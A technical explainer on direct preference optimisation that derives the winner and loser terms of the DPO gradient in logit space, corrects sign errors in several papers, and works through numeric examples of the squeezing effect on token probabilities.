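# Winner and loser terms in the gradient of the DPO loss, and what each contributes to unstable training

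## What DPO trains, and the quantities in its loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, a winner that a human or a model judge preferred and a loser that the judge rejected. Training raises the model's probability of the winner relative to that of the loser. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model and then optimises the language model against it. According to Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adoption took a few months because people first had to find the right data and some surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and others then used DPO or a variant of it. Olmo 3 and SmolLM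 3 still used it in 2025, though Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

The abstract of the 2023 DPO paper describes the algorithm as "stable". Many later papers call it unstable, and several of them attribute the instability to the gradient term that lowers the loser's probability.

### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network outputs a vector z of raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

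p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. All three share a denominator, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in view. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

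log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_k log π_θ(y_k | x, y_<k)

π_θ is the policy, the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and θ is its weights. These sums are large negative numbers. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. After one pass through the data, the log-probabilities were about −247 for the winners and −259 for the losers. A log-probability of −247 corresponds to a probability of about 10^−107. Any particular long response is improbable, so its log-probability matters only in comparison with something else.

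### The loss

DPO makes that comparison with a reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began. The idea comes out of the RLHF objective, which asks for a policy with high expected reward r and subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for distance from π_ref (the distance being the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). That problem has a known exact solution:

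π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which a rater prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, and the log-ratio of policy to reference serves as the reward.

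In the compact notation of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, the log-ratios of winner and loser are

Δ_w = log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

Δ_l = log π_θ(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)

and the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l))

The log-ratio gap is D = Δ_w − Δ_l, the margin is m = βD, and a = σ(m) is the probability of the rater's actual choice under the implied reward. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so D = 0, a = 0.5, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

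Suppose that some way into training a pair has these log-probabilities, invented but of realistic size:

| | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −247 | −250 | Δ_w = −3 |
| Loser | −259 | −272 | Δ_l = −13 |

The gap D is −3 − (−13) = 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). The 2023 paper's default of β = 0.1 gives m = 1, a = 0.731 and a loss of 0.313, which is less than half the starting loss. The winner is now about twenty times less probable than it was at the start, since e^−3 ≈ 0.05. A pair with Δ_w = +5 and Δ_l = −5 would have the same loss.

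β sets how much movement the loss calls for. At β = 0.1, bringing a up to 0.9 takes a gap of 22 nats, so the policy has to multiply the odds of winner over loser by about 3.5 billion relative to the reference. That sounds absurd, but over two responses of 200 tokens each it amounts to about 0.055 nats per token. A larger β reaches the same a with less movement.

Values of β are comparable only between losses that handle response length the same way. Standard DPO sums over tokens, while a variant used for the OLMo models divides each log-ratio by the length of its response. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a run with this variant and β = 5. That is fifty times the usual default, but the effect is smaller than the ratio suggests because dividing a log-ratio of −3 by 200 tokens shrinks it to −0.015. Because the reference model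 never changes, the same paper computes all reference log-probabilities once, before the first update, which avoids keeping a second model in memory during training.

### The 2023 reading of the gradient

The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the weights θ, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For each batch, gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

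For a single DPO pair the gradient is

∇_θ L = −β(1 − a) [∇_θ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

The reference model's log-probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the bracket and appear only in a. In Rafailov and colleagues' interpretation, which most later accounts repeat, descent along the winner term raises the winner's likelihood, descent along the loser term lowers the loser's, and the pair weight in front, β(1 − a), is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In the worked example, the pair weight has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.027. The ranking is by log-ratio, so a policy can give the loser more raw probability than the winner and still rank the pair correctly, provided that it favours the loser over the winner by less than the reference model does.

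The 2023 paper treats the pair weight as a safeguard. One of its baselines, unlikelihood training, directly raises log π_θ(y_w) and lowers log π_θ(y_l), so its gradient is the same bracket with a constant in place of the pair weight. On a summarisation task, this baseline's output degenerated into repetitions of the word "when", which the paper attributes to lowering likelihoods without limit. The evidence printed there is two sample outputs rather than a measured comparison, but it does show that training on the bracket can fail this way when no pair weight shrinks the gradient.

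The derivation in that paper's appendix mistakenly swaps y_w and y_l inside σ, so the weight as printed would be largest for pairs already in the right order. The formula in the main text and the published code are correct.

The pair weight multiplies the winner and loser terms by the same number, so it can shrink a pair's whole contribution but cannot change the relative size of the two terms. The 2023 reading does not compare the sizes of the two gradients in the bracket. Comparing them requires the derivatives with respect to the logits.

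### Five things that papers call instability

Users soon found that a winner's log-probability often falls during training, along with the loser's, although this reading suggests it should rise. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) list this first among several unexplained observations about DPO, which also include rising likelihood for tokens that appear in neither response and performance that is "relatively unstable" compared with RLHF with a reward model. They attribute all of these to one inherent instability in the training process. Zhang and colleagues likewise group together gradient spikes, overconfident outputs and poor calibration. The word "instability" therefore covers at least five separate observations, which need not share a cause.

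DPO training can lower the probability of the winner as well as that of the loser. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites six earlier papers that report this and names the effect likelihood displacement. It defines the effect as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the winners. The loss permits this because it depends only on D. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise notes that the objective does not directly constrain absolute likelihoods. This explains why the winner's probability can fall, but not why gradient descent so often lowers it when the loss could fall just as far with that probability rising.

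**Probability moving to responses outside the pair.** If the winner and loser both lose probability, other responses must gain it, and whether that does harm depends on which ones gain. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 (averaged over ten runs), but the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose. The winner's log-probability would show a sharp drop in both cases, but the meaning of the answer changed only in OLMo-1B. Razin and colleagues found a more serious case in safety training, where DPO on refusals cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

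Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked a range of responses similar to the winner or the loser and found that none of them gained probability during DPO. They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely token moves probability to the most likely token and away from nearly all the others. This sharpens the output distribution. Yan and colleagues instead expect the lost probability to disperse at random over unseen responses, which would flatten the distribution.

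Measurements on finished models suggest that DPO sharpens the output distribution, but by varying amounts. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes a 34 per cent fall in per-token entropy, from 1.175 to 0.776, to DPO in the Zephyr series of models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 sampled answers to the same prompt differ in meaning in two lines of Olmo 3. The DPO stage removed 23 per cent of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line and 4 per cent in the Think line, where supervised fine-tuning had already removed 62 per cent. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity in the Think line. The amount of sharpening therefore depends heavily on the data and on how much diversity remains after earlier training. Some sharpening may be desirable, since a model that stops giving wrong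 answers also becomes less diverse.

**Spikes in gradient norm** are the sense of instability closest to ordinary usage in optimisation, where an unstable run is one whose updates suddenly become very large. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, count a spike whenever the norm exceeds twice its running median. Their counts do not carry over to DPO because they trained with a related loss called NCA, but their caution that a plot of spikes cannot by itself establish the cause still applies. In DPO the pair weight never exceeds β, so a spike has to come from the gradients inside the bracket. Variants that reweight pairs lose this bound. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) reports a stress test on a 7-billion-parameter model with 30 per cent of the labels inverted and no gradient clipping, in which an uncapped version of its own method produced spikes orders of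 magnitude high while plain DPO stayed bounded. The winner can steadily lose probability even when the gradient norm is smooth.

**Fluctuating evaluation accuracy** means that scores on downstream tasks swing with small changes to the set-up, or rise and then collapse. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps. One improved three of the benchmark's domains, while another overfitted and lowered the banking score to 0.01. In *SynPO* (2025), a study of video captioning, a DPO model outperformed its supervised starting point at first, then fell below it as training continued.

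Some of this may well follow from the winner's falling probability. In the tool-calling experiments, a positive Δ_w was a better sign of a good checkpoint than the margin. But *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance peaks at different amounts of preference training for different kinds of task. A checkpoint that is past its peak on one task and short of it on another will look erratic even if both gradient terms behave as the 2023 paper described.

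## Deriving the gradient with respect to the logits and splitting it in two

The bracket in the 2023 gradient contains derivatives with respect to the weights, which number in the billions in a large model. The weights affect the loss only through the logits, so the derivation can stop there. In logit space, each term has one component per vocabulary token at each position, and one short formula gives every component. The chain rule goes from the loss to the margin, then to the log-probability of each token, and then to the logits.

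### From the loss to the log-probability of each token

The loss L = −log σ(m) equals log(1 + e^−m), so its derivative with respect to the margin is

dL/dm = −e^−m / (1 + e^−m) = −σ(−m) = −(1 − a)

Some papers write σ(−m) and others 1 − a for the same number. The derivative lies between −1 and 0, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, but by less and less as a approaches 1.

The margin is β times a sum of token log-probabilities, with a plus sign for winner tokens and a minus sign for loser tokens, plus a constant from the reference model. Its derivative is therefore β with respect to the log-probability of any winner token and −β with respect to that of any loser token. Multiplying the two steps gives

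∂L/∂ log π_θ(winner token) = −β(1 − a)

∂L/∂ log π_θ(loser token) = +β(1 − a)

Neither expression depends on the token's identity or position. The value of a comes from the log-probabilities of the two complete responses, so all tokens in a pair share the same a. The uniform scaling by β is a consequence of the loss, which contains only the two sums, although *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls it an assumption of DPO.

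Ren and Sutherland misleadingly describe a as the value "for the l-th token", although the formula in their appendix computes it from whole responses. The difference is large. In the earlier worked example, a gap of 10 nats gave a pair weight of 0.027. If both responses had 200 tokens and each token had its own a, computed from an equal share of the gap, each share would be 0.05 nats, each a would be 0.501, and the weight would be 0.0499, almost its starting value. The weight would hardly shrink during training, so the safeguard in the 2023 paper would have almost no effect. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) clarifies that β(1 − a) rescales the learning rate for the whole response and that DPO has no such rescaling for single tokens.

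### From the log-probability to the logits

Take one position, and let c be the token that the data has there. By the definition of softmax,

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first part has derivative 1 with respect to z_c and 0 with respect to every other logit. The second part, the logarithm of the sum, has derivative exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j) = p_i with respect to z_i. Subtracting gives 1 − p_c for the token in the data and −p_i for every other token. As a vector,

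∇_z log p_c = e − p

where e is the one-hot vector of c, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. For the three-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second token in the data, e − p is (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). The components sum to zero, as they must, because adding a constant to all the logits changes no probability.

Ren and Sutherland reach the same result by a longer route, through the probabilities. The derivative of log p_c with respect to p_c is 1/p_c, and the derivative of the softmax contributes a factor p_c that cancels it. (The softmax matrix they print has 1 − p_i² on its diagonal where it should have p_i(1 − p_i), but their result is right.) Because of this cancellation, every component of e − p stays between −1 and 1, even for a token with probability 10^−6, where 1/p_c is a million. Yan and colleagues likewise find that the token-level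 logit gradients of the two responses are on the same scale.

A response has many positions, each with its own logit vector. In training, the model reads the response from the data instead of sampling its own, a practice called teacher forcing. The context at every position is therefore fixed, and the logits at a position affect only the log-probability of the token at that position. This keeps the formula for a whole response as simple as the one for a single token:

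Winner term, at each winner position: β(1 − a)(p − e_w)

Loser term, at each loser position: β(1 − a)(e_l − p)

Here p is the policy's prediction at a given position, and e_w and e_l are the one-hot vectors of the winner's and the loser's token there. In *The Alignment Paradox*, a study of confident factual errors after post-training, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same two expressions one component at a time, with consistent signs throughout.

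The vector p − e is also the gradient of the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π_θ(y). So the winner term is the pair weight times the fine-tuning gradient on the winner, and the loser term is minus the pair weight times the fine-tuning gradient on the loser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) bases its analysis on this and models the loser as a training example with a negative learning rate.

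At β = 0.1, the pair weight is at most 0.1, so if both losses sum over tokens and use the same learning rate, a given residual moves the logits at most a tenth as far under DPO as under supervised fine-tuning. The formula therefore does not support Huang and colleagues' description of the pair weight as an "external accelerator" that supervised fine-tuning lacks. DPO instead differs by adding the term of opposite sign.

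### Shared prefix, first differing token and suffix

Whether the two terms cancel depends on whether they act on the same logits, and that changes along the response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, split the positions into those before, at and after the token where the responses differ. One of their test sets has a convenient example. The winner is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the loser has "negative" in place of "positive". Counting each word as one token:

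| Positions | Tokens | Gradient of the loss with respect to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | It has a | 0 |
| First differing token | positive / negative | β(1 − a)(e_l − e_w) |
| Suffix, winner's logits | sentiment based on my judgement | β(1 − a)(p − e_w) |
| Suffix, loser's logits | sentiment based on my judgement | β(1 − a)(e_l − q) |

In the last row, q is the policy's prediction in the loser's context, which differs from its prediction p in the winner's.

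In the shared prefix ("It", "has" and "a"), both responses have the same context and the same next token at each position, so p is the same in both terms and e_w = e_l. The sum (p − e) + (e − p) is therefore zero, and the loss doesn't directly raise or lower the probabilities of these tokens, however long the prefix is. Their probabilities can still change, because updates for later tokens alter weights that also affect the prefix.

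**First differing token.** The contexts are still identical when the model predicts the fourth word, so p is again the same in both terms and cancels. The two one-hot vectors remain. In the three-token vocabulary, let the winner have the second token and the loser the third, at the start of training, when the pair weight is 0.05:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 (winner) | Token 3 (loser) |
|---|---|---|---|
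| Winner term | 0.033 | −0.038 | 0.005 |
| Loser term | −0.033 | −0.012 | 0.046 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.050 | 0.050 |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Gradient descent subtracts the sum, so it raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount, and it leaves every other logit unchanged. The loser term is slightly longer than the winner term here, because its residual has length 1.15 and the winner's has length 1.01, but comparing these lengths would suggest an imbalance that the update does not have.

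Huang and colleagues say that the DPO gradient can vanish when the probability of the winner's token reaches one or when the margin goes to infinity. At the first differing token, only the second condition applies, because p cancels. The gradient there remains β(1 − a)(e_l − e_w) even when the policy is already certain of the winner's token.

When both answers are a single token, there are no other positions to consider, and gradient descent on the logits themselves would always raise the winner's probability. Yet in the single-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues, the probability of "Yes" fell sharply even though "Yes" was the winner. The logit gradient cannot account for that fall, so the cause must lie in how updating the weights changes the logits, which can differ from the change that descent on the logits would make.

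If the longer response begins with the full text of the shorter one, they first differ where the shorter response has its end-of-sequence token and the longer one has its next token.

In the **suffix**, from the fifth word on, one context contains "positive" and the other "negative", so the policy computes separate predictions, p and q, from separate logit vectors, even where the next word is the same in both responses. The winner term acts only on the winner's logits and the loser term only on the loser's, so the two terms don't cancel in logit space. Two responses written independently usually diverge within a few words, so nearly all of their tokens are in the suffix.

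Ren gives the example of a winner that begins "I think" and a loser that begins "I don't believe". He notes that the two gradients cancel fully only at "I" and that the cancellation weakens as the responses become less alike. As the table above shows, p also cancels at "think" and "don't", because the context is still shared, which leaves only the two one-hot vectors. From the third word on, the gradients no longer cancel in logit space.

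He also used a toy model to test whether the mismatch matters. The model predicts each token from the previous one alone, with 16 tokens, fixed random features and randomly drawn sequences. A paired update in a single shared context produces no squeezing effect, since p cancels. But after training on whole sequences of equal length, with positive and negative updates of equal strength, the predicted distributions became visibly more peaked. So mismatched contexts are enough to produce sharpening. The test doesn't show how much sharpening they produce in a language model, because real winners and losers are far from random strings.

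In their treatment of the suffix, Yuan and colleagues give the two responses separate distributions after the differing token, but then subtract the two gradients row by row, as if both acted on the same logits. For a word that appears in both suffixes, this gives (e − p) − (e − q) = q − p as the direction of descent. They assume that each suffix word is at least as likely in the winner's context as in the loser's, and every other word at most as likely, and conclude that the winner's suffix tokens lose probability. This does not follow if the logits are separate, because only the winner term then acts on the winner's suffix, and it raises the probability of every word there. The subtraction makes more sense as a rough model of shared weights, where an update to one suffix also affects the other. Their tests on GPT-2 small, in which winners with a suffix lost log-probability, are consistent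 with that reading but do not support the result for separate logits.

### Keeping the signs straight

Sign errors are common in this derivation because three closely related vectors differ only in sign or scale:

| | Winner position | Loser position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the token's log-probability | e_w − p | e_l − p |
| Gradient of the loss | β(1 − a)(p − e_w) | β(1 − a)(e_l − p) |
| Direction of descent | β(1 − a)(e_w − p) | β(1 − a)(p − e_l) |

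Zhang and colleagues mix up the first two rows. Their appendix correctly derives dL/dm = −(1 − a), and then defines g_w and g_l as the gradients of log π_θ with respect to the logits. By the softmax step these are e_w − p and e_l − p. The appendix instead gives them as π − y, which in the notation used here is p − e, the exact negative. Its final line reads

∇_z L = β(1 − a)(g_w − g_l)

and the minus sign from dL/dm has disappeared. The two slips offset each other. If g stands for p − e, the final line is correct. If g stands for the gradient of log π_θ, as both the appendix and the main text define it, the line has the wrong sign, and anyone who coded it that way and ran gradient descent would train the model to prefer the losers. The consistent version with their definition of g is

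∇_z L = −β(1 − a)(g_w − g_l) = β(1 − a)[(p − e_w) − (q − e_l)]

The same slip recurs in the gradient of their modified loss. It does no harm to a program that differentiates the loss automatically, since such a program never uses the printed formula. (Their main text also prints gradients of the reference model inside the bracket, which the appendix correctly drops.)

The corrected formula has q in the loser's half because each prediction depends on the preceding response tokens as well as the prompt. Only at the first differing token does p cancel, leaving e_l − e_w and making the two terms evenly matched. Zhang and colleagues write both predictions as π_θ(·|x), as though they depended on the prompt alone, which makes p seem to cancel at every position. Ren and Sutherland avoid the problem by using a separate symbol for each response's context.

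They have a sign mismatch of their own, though a harmless one. They define the loser's residual as the gradient of the loss with respect to the loser's logits, which is β(1 − a)(e_l − p), but print β(1 − a)(p − e_l). Their complete update formula is still correct because it has a minus sign in front of the loser's part, but the printed residual on its own is the negative of the gradient.

Yuan and colleagues print two versions of the change in the winner's log-probability at the first differing token. With free logits and a step of size one, the change is the inner product of e_w − p, the gradient of that log-probability, with e_w − e_l, the direction of descent:

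(e_w − p) · (e_w − e_l) = 1 − p_w + p_l

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the winner's and the loser's token. Their appendix has this formula, while the theorem in the main text has p_w and p_l the other way round. In the three-token example the correct value is 0.845 and the misprinted one 1.155. Both are positive, so the theorem is right that the winner's token gains, but the misprint has the gain growing as the winner becomes more probable, when in fact it shrinks.

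### Checking the split by automatic differentiation

Libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients automatically, and their `detach` operation keeps a number's value but treats it as a constant. Detaching one log-probability at a time separates the two terms. In the sketch below, `lp_w` and `lp_l` are the summed log-probabilities of the winner and loser under the policy, and `ref_w` and `ref_l` are those under the reference model.

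```python
m = beta * ((lp_w - ref_w) - (lp_l - ref_l))
weight = (beta * torch.sigmoid(-m)).detach()   # pair weight, held fixed

full   = -F.logsigmoid(m)
winner = -weight * (lp_w - lp_l.detach())
loser  = -weight * (lp_w.detach() - lp_l)

g_full   = torch.autograd.grad(full,   weights, retain_graph=True)
g_winner = torch.autograd.grad(winner, weights, retain_graph=True)
g_loser  = torch.autograd.grad(loser,  weights)
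```

For every weight tensor, `g_winner` plus `g_loser` should equal `g_full` up to rounding. Only the gradients of `winner` and `loser` matter, not their values. If the sum equals `-g_full` instead, the likely cause is a sign error like the one in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

The pair weight a has to be the same in all three calculations. Deleting the loser from the loss to get the winner term changes a. In the worked example, setting Δ_l to zero moves the gap from 10 nats to −3 and the pair weight from 0.027 to 0.057, which makes the winner term more than twice as large as it should be. Detaching the loser's log-probability instead keeps its value in the loss, so a doesn't change.

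The formulas themselves can be tested by differentiating `winner` with respect to the winner's logits and comparing the result with β(1 − a)(p − e_w) at each position, then doing the same for the loser with β(1 − a)(e_l − p). Most training code runs the two responses as separate sequences and so computes the logits of the shared prefix twice. The gradients on the two copies are individually non-zero and cancel only when added. This check works best with 32-bit arithmetic or better and with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, switched off. With dropout on, the two copies of the prefix pass through slightly different networks, so p differs between them and the sum is not zero even though the derivation is correct.

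## Working out what one step of each term does to the probabilities

A gradient descent step on the loser term lowers the logit of the loser's token and raises every other logit, but sometimes only one of the other tokens gains probability. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit rises a little can still lose probability if another token's logit rises a lot.

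### From logit changes to probability changes

For a small change dz in the logits, the softmax derivative found earlier gives

d log p_i = dz_i − Σ_j p_j dz_j

The sum on the right is the average change in the logits, weighted by each token's probability. A token gains probability when its logit rises by more than that average. If one token has most of the probability, the average is close to the change in that token's logit.

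Suppose that the logits at each position are free to move, so that a step of gradient descent changes them exactly along the direction of descent. Let s be the learning rate times the pair weight. The winner term then changes the logits by s(e_w − p) and the loser term changes them by s(p − e_l). Substituting these gives the changes in log-probability:

| | The term's own token | Any other token i |
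|---|---|---|
| Winner term | +s(1 − 2p_w + C) | −s(p_i + p_w − C) |
| Loser term | −s(1 − 2p_l + C) | +s(p_i + p_l − C) |

Here C = Σ_j p_j². *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) calls this the collision probability, because it is the chance that two independent draws from p give the same token. It ranges from 1/V, when p is uniform over V tokens, to 1, when one token is certain.

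The factor in the middle column is the squared length of the residual, so it is never negative, and each term always moves its own token the intended way. The other tokens can go either way. Under the loser term, token i gains only if p_i + p_l is greater than C. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive this rule for reinforcement learning, where a response that scores above or below average takes the place of the winner or the loser. (This is Zhichen Ren, not the Yi Ren who described the squeezing effect.)

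### Three updates on a four-token vocabulary

All the changes in the tables below are per unit of s.

**Winner term, likely winner.** The first token is the winner, and C is 0.537.

| Token | p | Change in logit | Change in log p | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner) | 0.70 | +0.300 | +0.137 | +0.096 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.200 | −0.363 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −0.080 | −0.243 | −0.019 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.020 | −0.183 | −0.004 |

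The winner rises and the rest fall, as the 2023 reading of the gradient would suggest.

**Loser term, likely loser.** The first token is now the loser, and C is 0.365.

| Token | p | Change in logit | Change in log p | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loser) | 0.50 | −0.500 | −0.365 | −0.183 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.300 | +0.435 | +0.131 |
| 3 | 0.15 | +0.150 | +0.285 | +0.043 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.185 | +0.009 |

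If the loser's probability alone exceeds C, every alternative gains probability, because p_i + p_l then exceeds C for every i. The alternatives always gain when the loser is the most likely token, because the largest probability is never smaller than C.

**Loser term, unlikely loser.** The last token is the loser, and C is 0.817.

| Token | p | Change in logit | Change in log p | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
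| 1 | 0.900 | +0.900 | +0.088 | +0.080 |
| 2 | 0.080 | +0.080 | −0.732 | −0.059 |
| 3 | 0.015 | +0.015 | −0.797 | −0.012 |
| 4 (loser) | 0.005 | −0.995 | −1.807 | −0.009 |

Only the top token gains probability. The logits of tokens 2 and 3 also rise, but their probabilities fall because those rises are far smaller than the average change of 0.812, which comes almost entirely from the top token. About a ninth of the top token's gain comes from the loser, and nearly three quarters comes from token 2, which the rater never rejected.

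Ren explains this through the softmax denominator. The loser's probability can fall because its own logit falls or because the denominator grows, and raising the largest logit increases the denominator most. Here the loser's log-probability falls by 1.807, of which 0.995 comes from its own lower logit and 0.812 from the larger denominator. Every token has the same denominator, so its growth also pushes down the probabilities of tokens 2 and 3.

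The last two examples differ in both how peaked the distribution is and how likely the loser is. To separate these two effects, we can apply the loser term to token 4 of the flatter distribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), which changes the log-probabilities by +0.185, −0.015, −0.165 and −1.265. So an unlikely loser is enough to make the middle tokens fall, and a more peaked distribution makes them fall much faster.

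These figures are first-order approximations, and s is far below 1 in real training. They are fairly accurate even at s = 1, where the exact changes in the third example are +0.060, −0.760, −0.825 and −1.835. The exact change is never above the first-order one, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. So any token that becomes less likely under the first-order rule also becomes less likely after a large step.

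If token 4 were the winner in the third example, the winner term would flip every sign, so the top token would fall and tokens 2 and 3 would rise along with the winner. Raising an unlikely token can therefore flatten the distribution, as YSS and colleagues point out. A positive update pushes down all the other classes in general only when p_w is at least C, although Ren and Sutherland describe this effect as consistent across settings.

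The two loser examples also have opposite effects on entropy. Per unit of s, the loser term raises entropy by 0.139 nats in the second example and lowers it by 0.238 nats in the third. YSS and colleagues show that a small step against a token with probability below C always lowers entropy, while a step against a token above C tends to raise it. They trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, using only one kind of update in each run, and entropy moved in the predicted direction for each kind. Runs that pushed down only likely tokens drifted into random text. Runs that pushed down only unlikely tokens often improved at first, then collapsed into confident, repetitive or generic output. The test did not use DPO, but the logit gradient has the same form.

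### What Ren and Sutherland prove about the squeezing effect

The third example is a small case of the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland summarise in five statements. They call two of the statements guarantees and the other three trends.

| Statement about a step on the loser term | Status |
|---|---|
| The loser's token loses probability | Guarantee |
| The most likely of the other tokens gains | Guarantee |
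| Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose | Trend |
| A more peaked distribution squeezes more | Trend |
| A less likely loser squeezes more | Trend |

Their proof is for multi-class logistic regression. A fixed network turns the input into a feature vector φ, and training changes only the linear layer that maps φ to logits. Gradient descent on that layer moves the logits along the logit gradient, with the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of φ. The logits in this model are therefore free to move in the sense used above, and s can absorb the extra factor. (Ren and Sutherland represent the loser term by a negative learning rate.)

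The proof compares a token's probability after the step with its probability before:

p_i(new) / p_i(old) = Σ_j exp(z_j) / Σ_j b_j exp(z_j), where b_j = exp(dz_j − dz_i)

The factor b_j is above 1 if token j's logit rises by more than token i's. If at least one factor is above 1 and none is below 1, the denominator is larger than the numerator and token i loses probability. If at least one is below 1 and none is above 1, token i gains probability.

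For the first guarantee, let i be the loser's token. Every other token has the factor b_j = exp(s(1 + p_j − p_l)), which is above 1 because p_l < 1 makes the exponent positive. The loser's own factor is exactly 1, so its probability falls.

For the second claim, let i be the most likely token other than the loser. Its logit rises by s·p_i, and no other logit rises by more, so the ratio of any other token's probability to token i's is multiplied by a factor of at most 1. The loser's factor is exp(s(p_l − 1 − p_i)), which is below 1, so token i's probability rises. Both arguments hold for a step of any size.

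Of the remaining claims, the appendix proves only that all the alternatives gain equally when the distribution is uniform. For a slightly uneven distribution, it argues that smaller probabilities tend to fall, but adds that this "might not have any guarantees". For a very peaked one, it approximates the sums by their largest term and concludes that every probability except the top token's falls. Its argument that a less likely loser makes the squeeze worse is also informal, though simulations support it.

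Parts of these trends can be made exact. For any two tokens i and k other than the loser, a step of any size changes log(p_i/p_k) by exactly s(p_i − p_k), so the likelier token's probability always grows relative to the other's. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves a related result for negative updates in reinforcement learning. When the probabilities of all tokens except the penalised one are rescaled to sum to 1, their entropy never rises, and a larger step lowers it by at least as much as a smaller one. In the third example, a step of s = 1 cuts this entropy from 0.36 to 0.20 nats. But this result concerns relative shares, so the alternatives can become more unequal even while all of their probabilities rise, as in the second example.

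If the top token is not the loser and has probability above about 0.618, the probability of every other token falls. This is because the loser and any third token together have probability at most 1 − p_top, while C is at least p_top². When p_top is above 0.618 (the positive root of p² = 1 − p), p_top² is larger than 1 − p_top. Language models often give their top token a probability this high.

The trend for unlikely losers levels off. The loser's probability enters the formula for the other tokens only through p_i + p_l − C, so once p_l is far below C, lowering it further has little effect on them. If the loser in the third example had a probability of practically zero and the top token had the extra 0.005, each change in log-probability would stay within 0.02 of its value in that example. An extremely unlikely loser therefore has about the same squeezing effect as a merely unlikely one,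 unless the pair weight has shrunk in the meantime.

Ren and Sutherland also ran the logistic regression with 50 classes, 5 random features and a learning rate of 0.5. When every class began with a probability near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution with most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which began at about 10^−5, sharply raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more obvious with 1,000 classes, but Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be because the feature vectors were longer, which made the effective steps larger.

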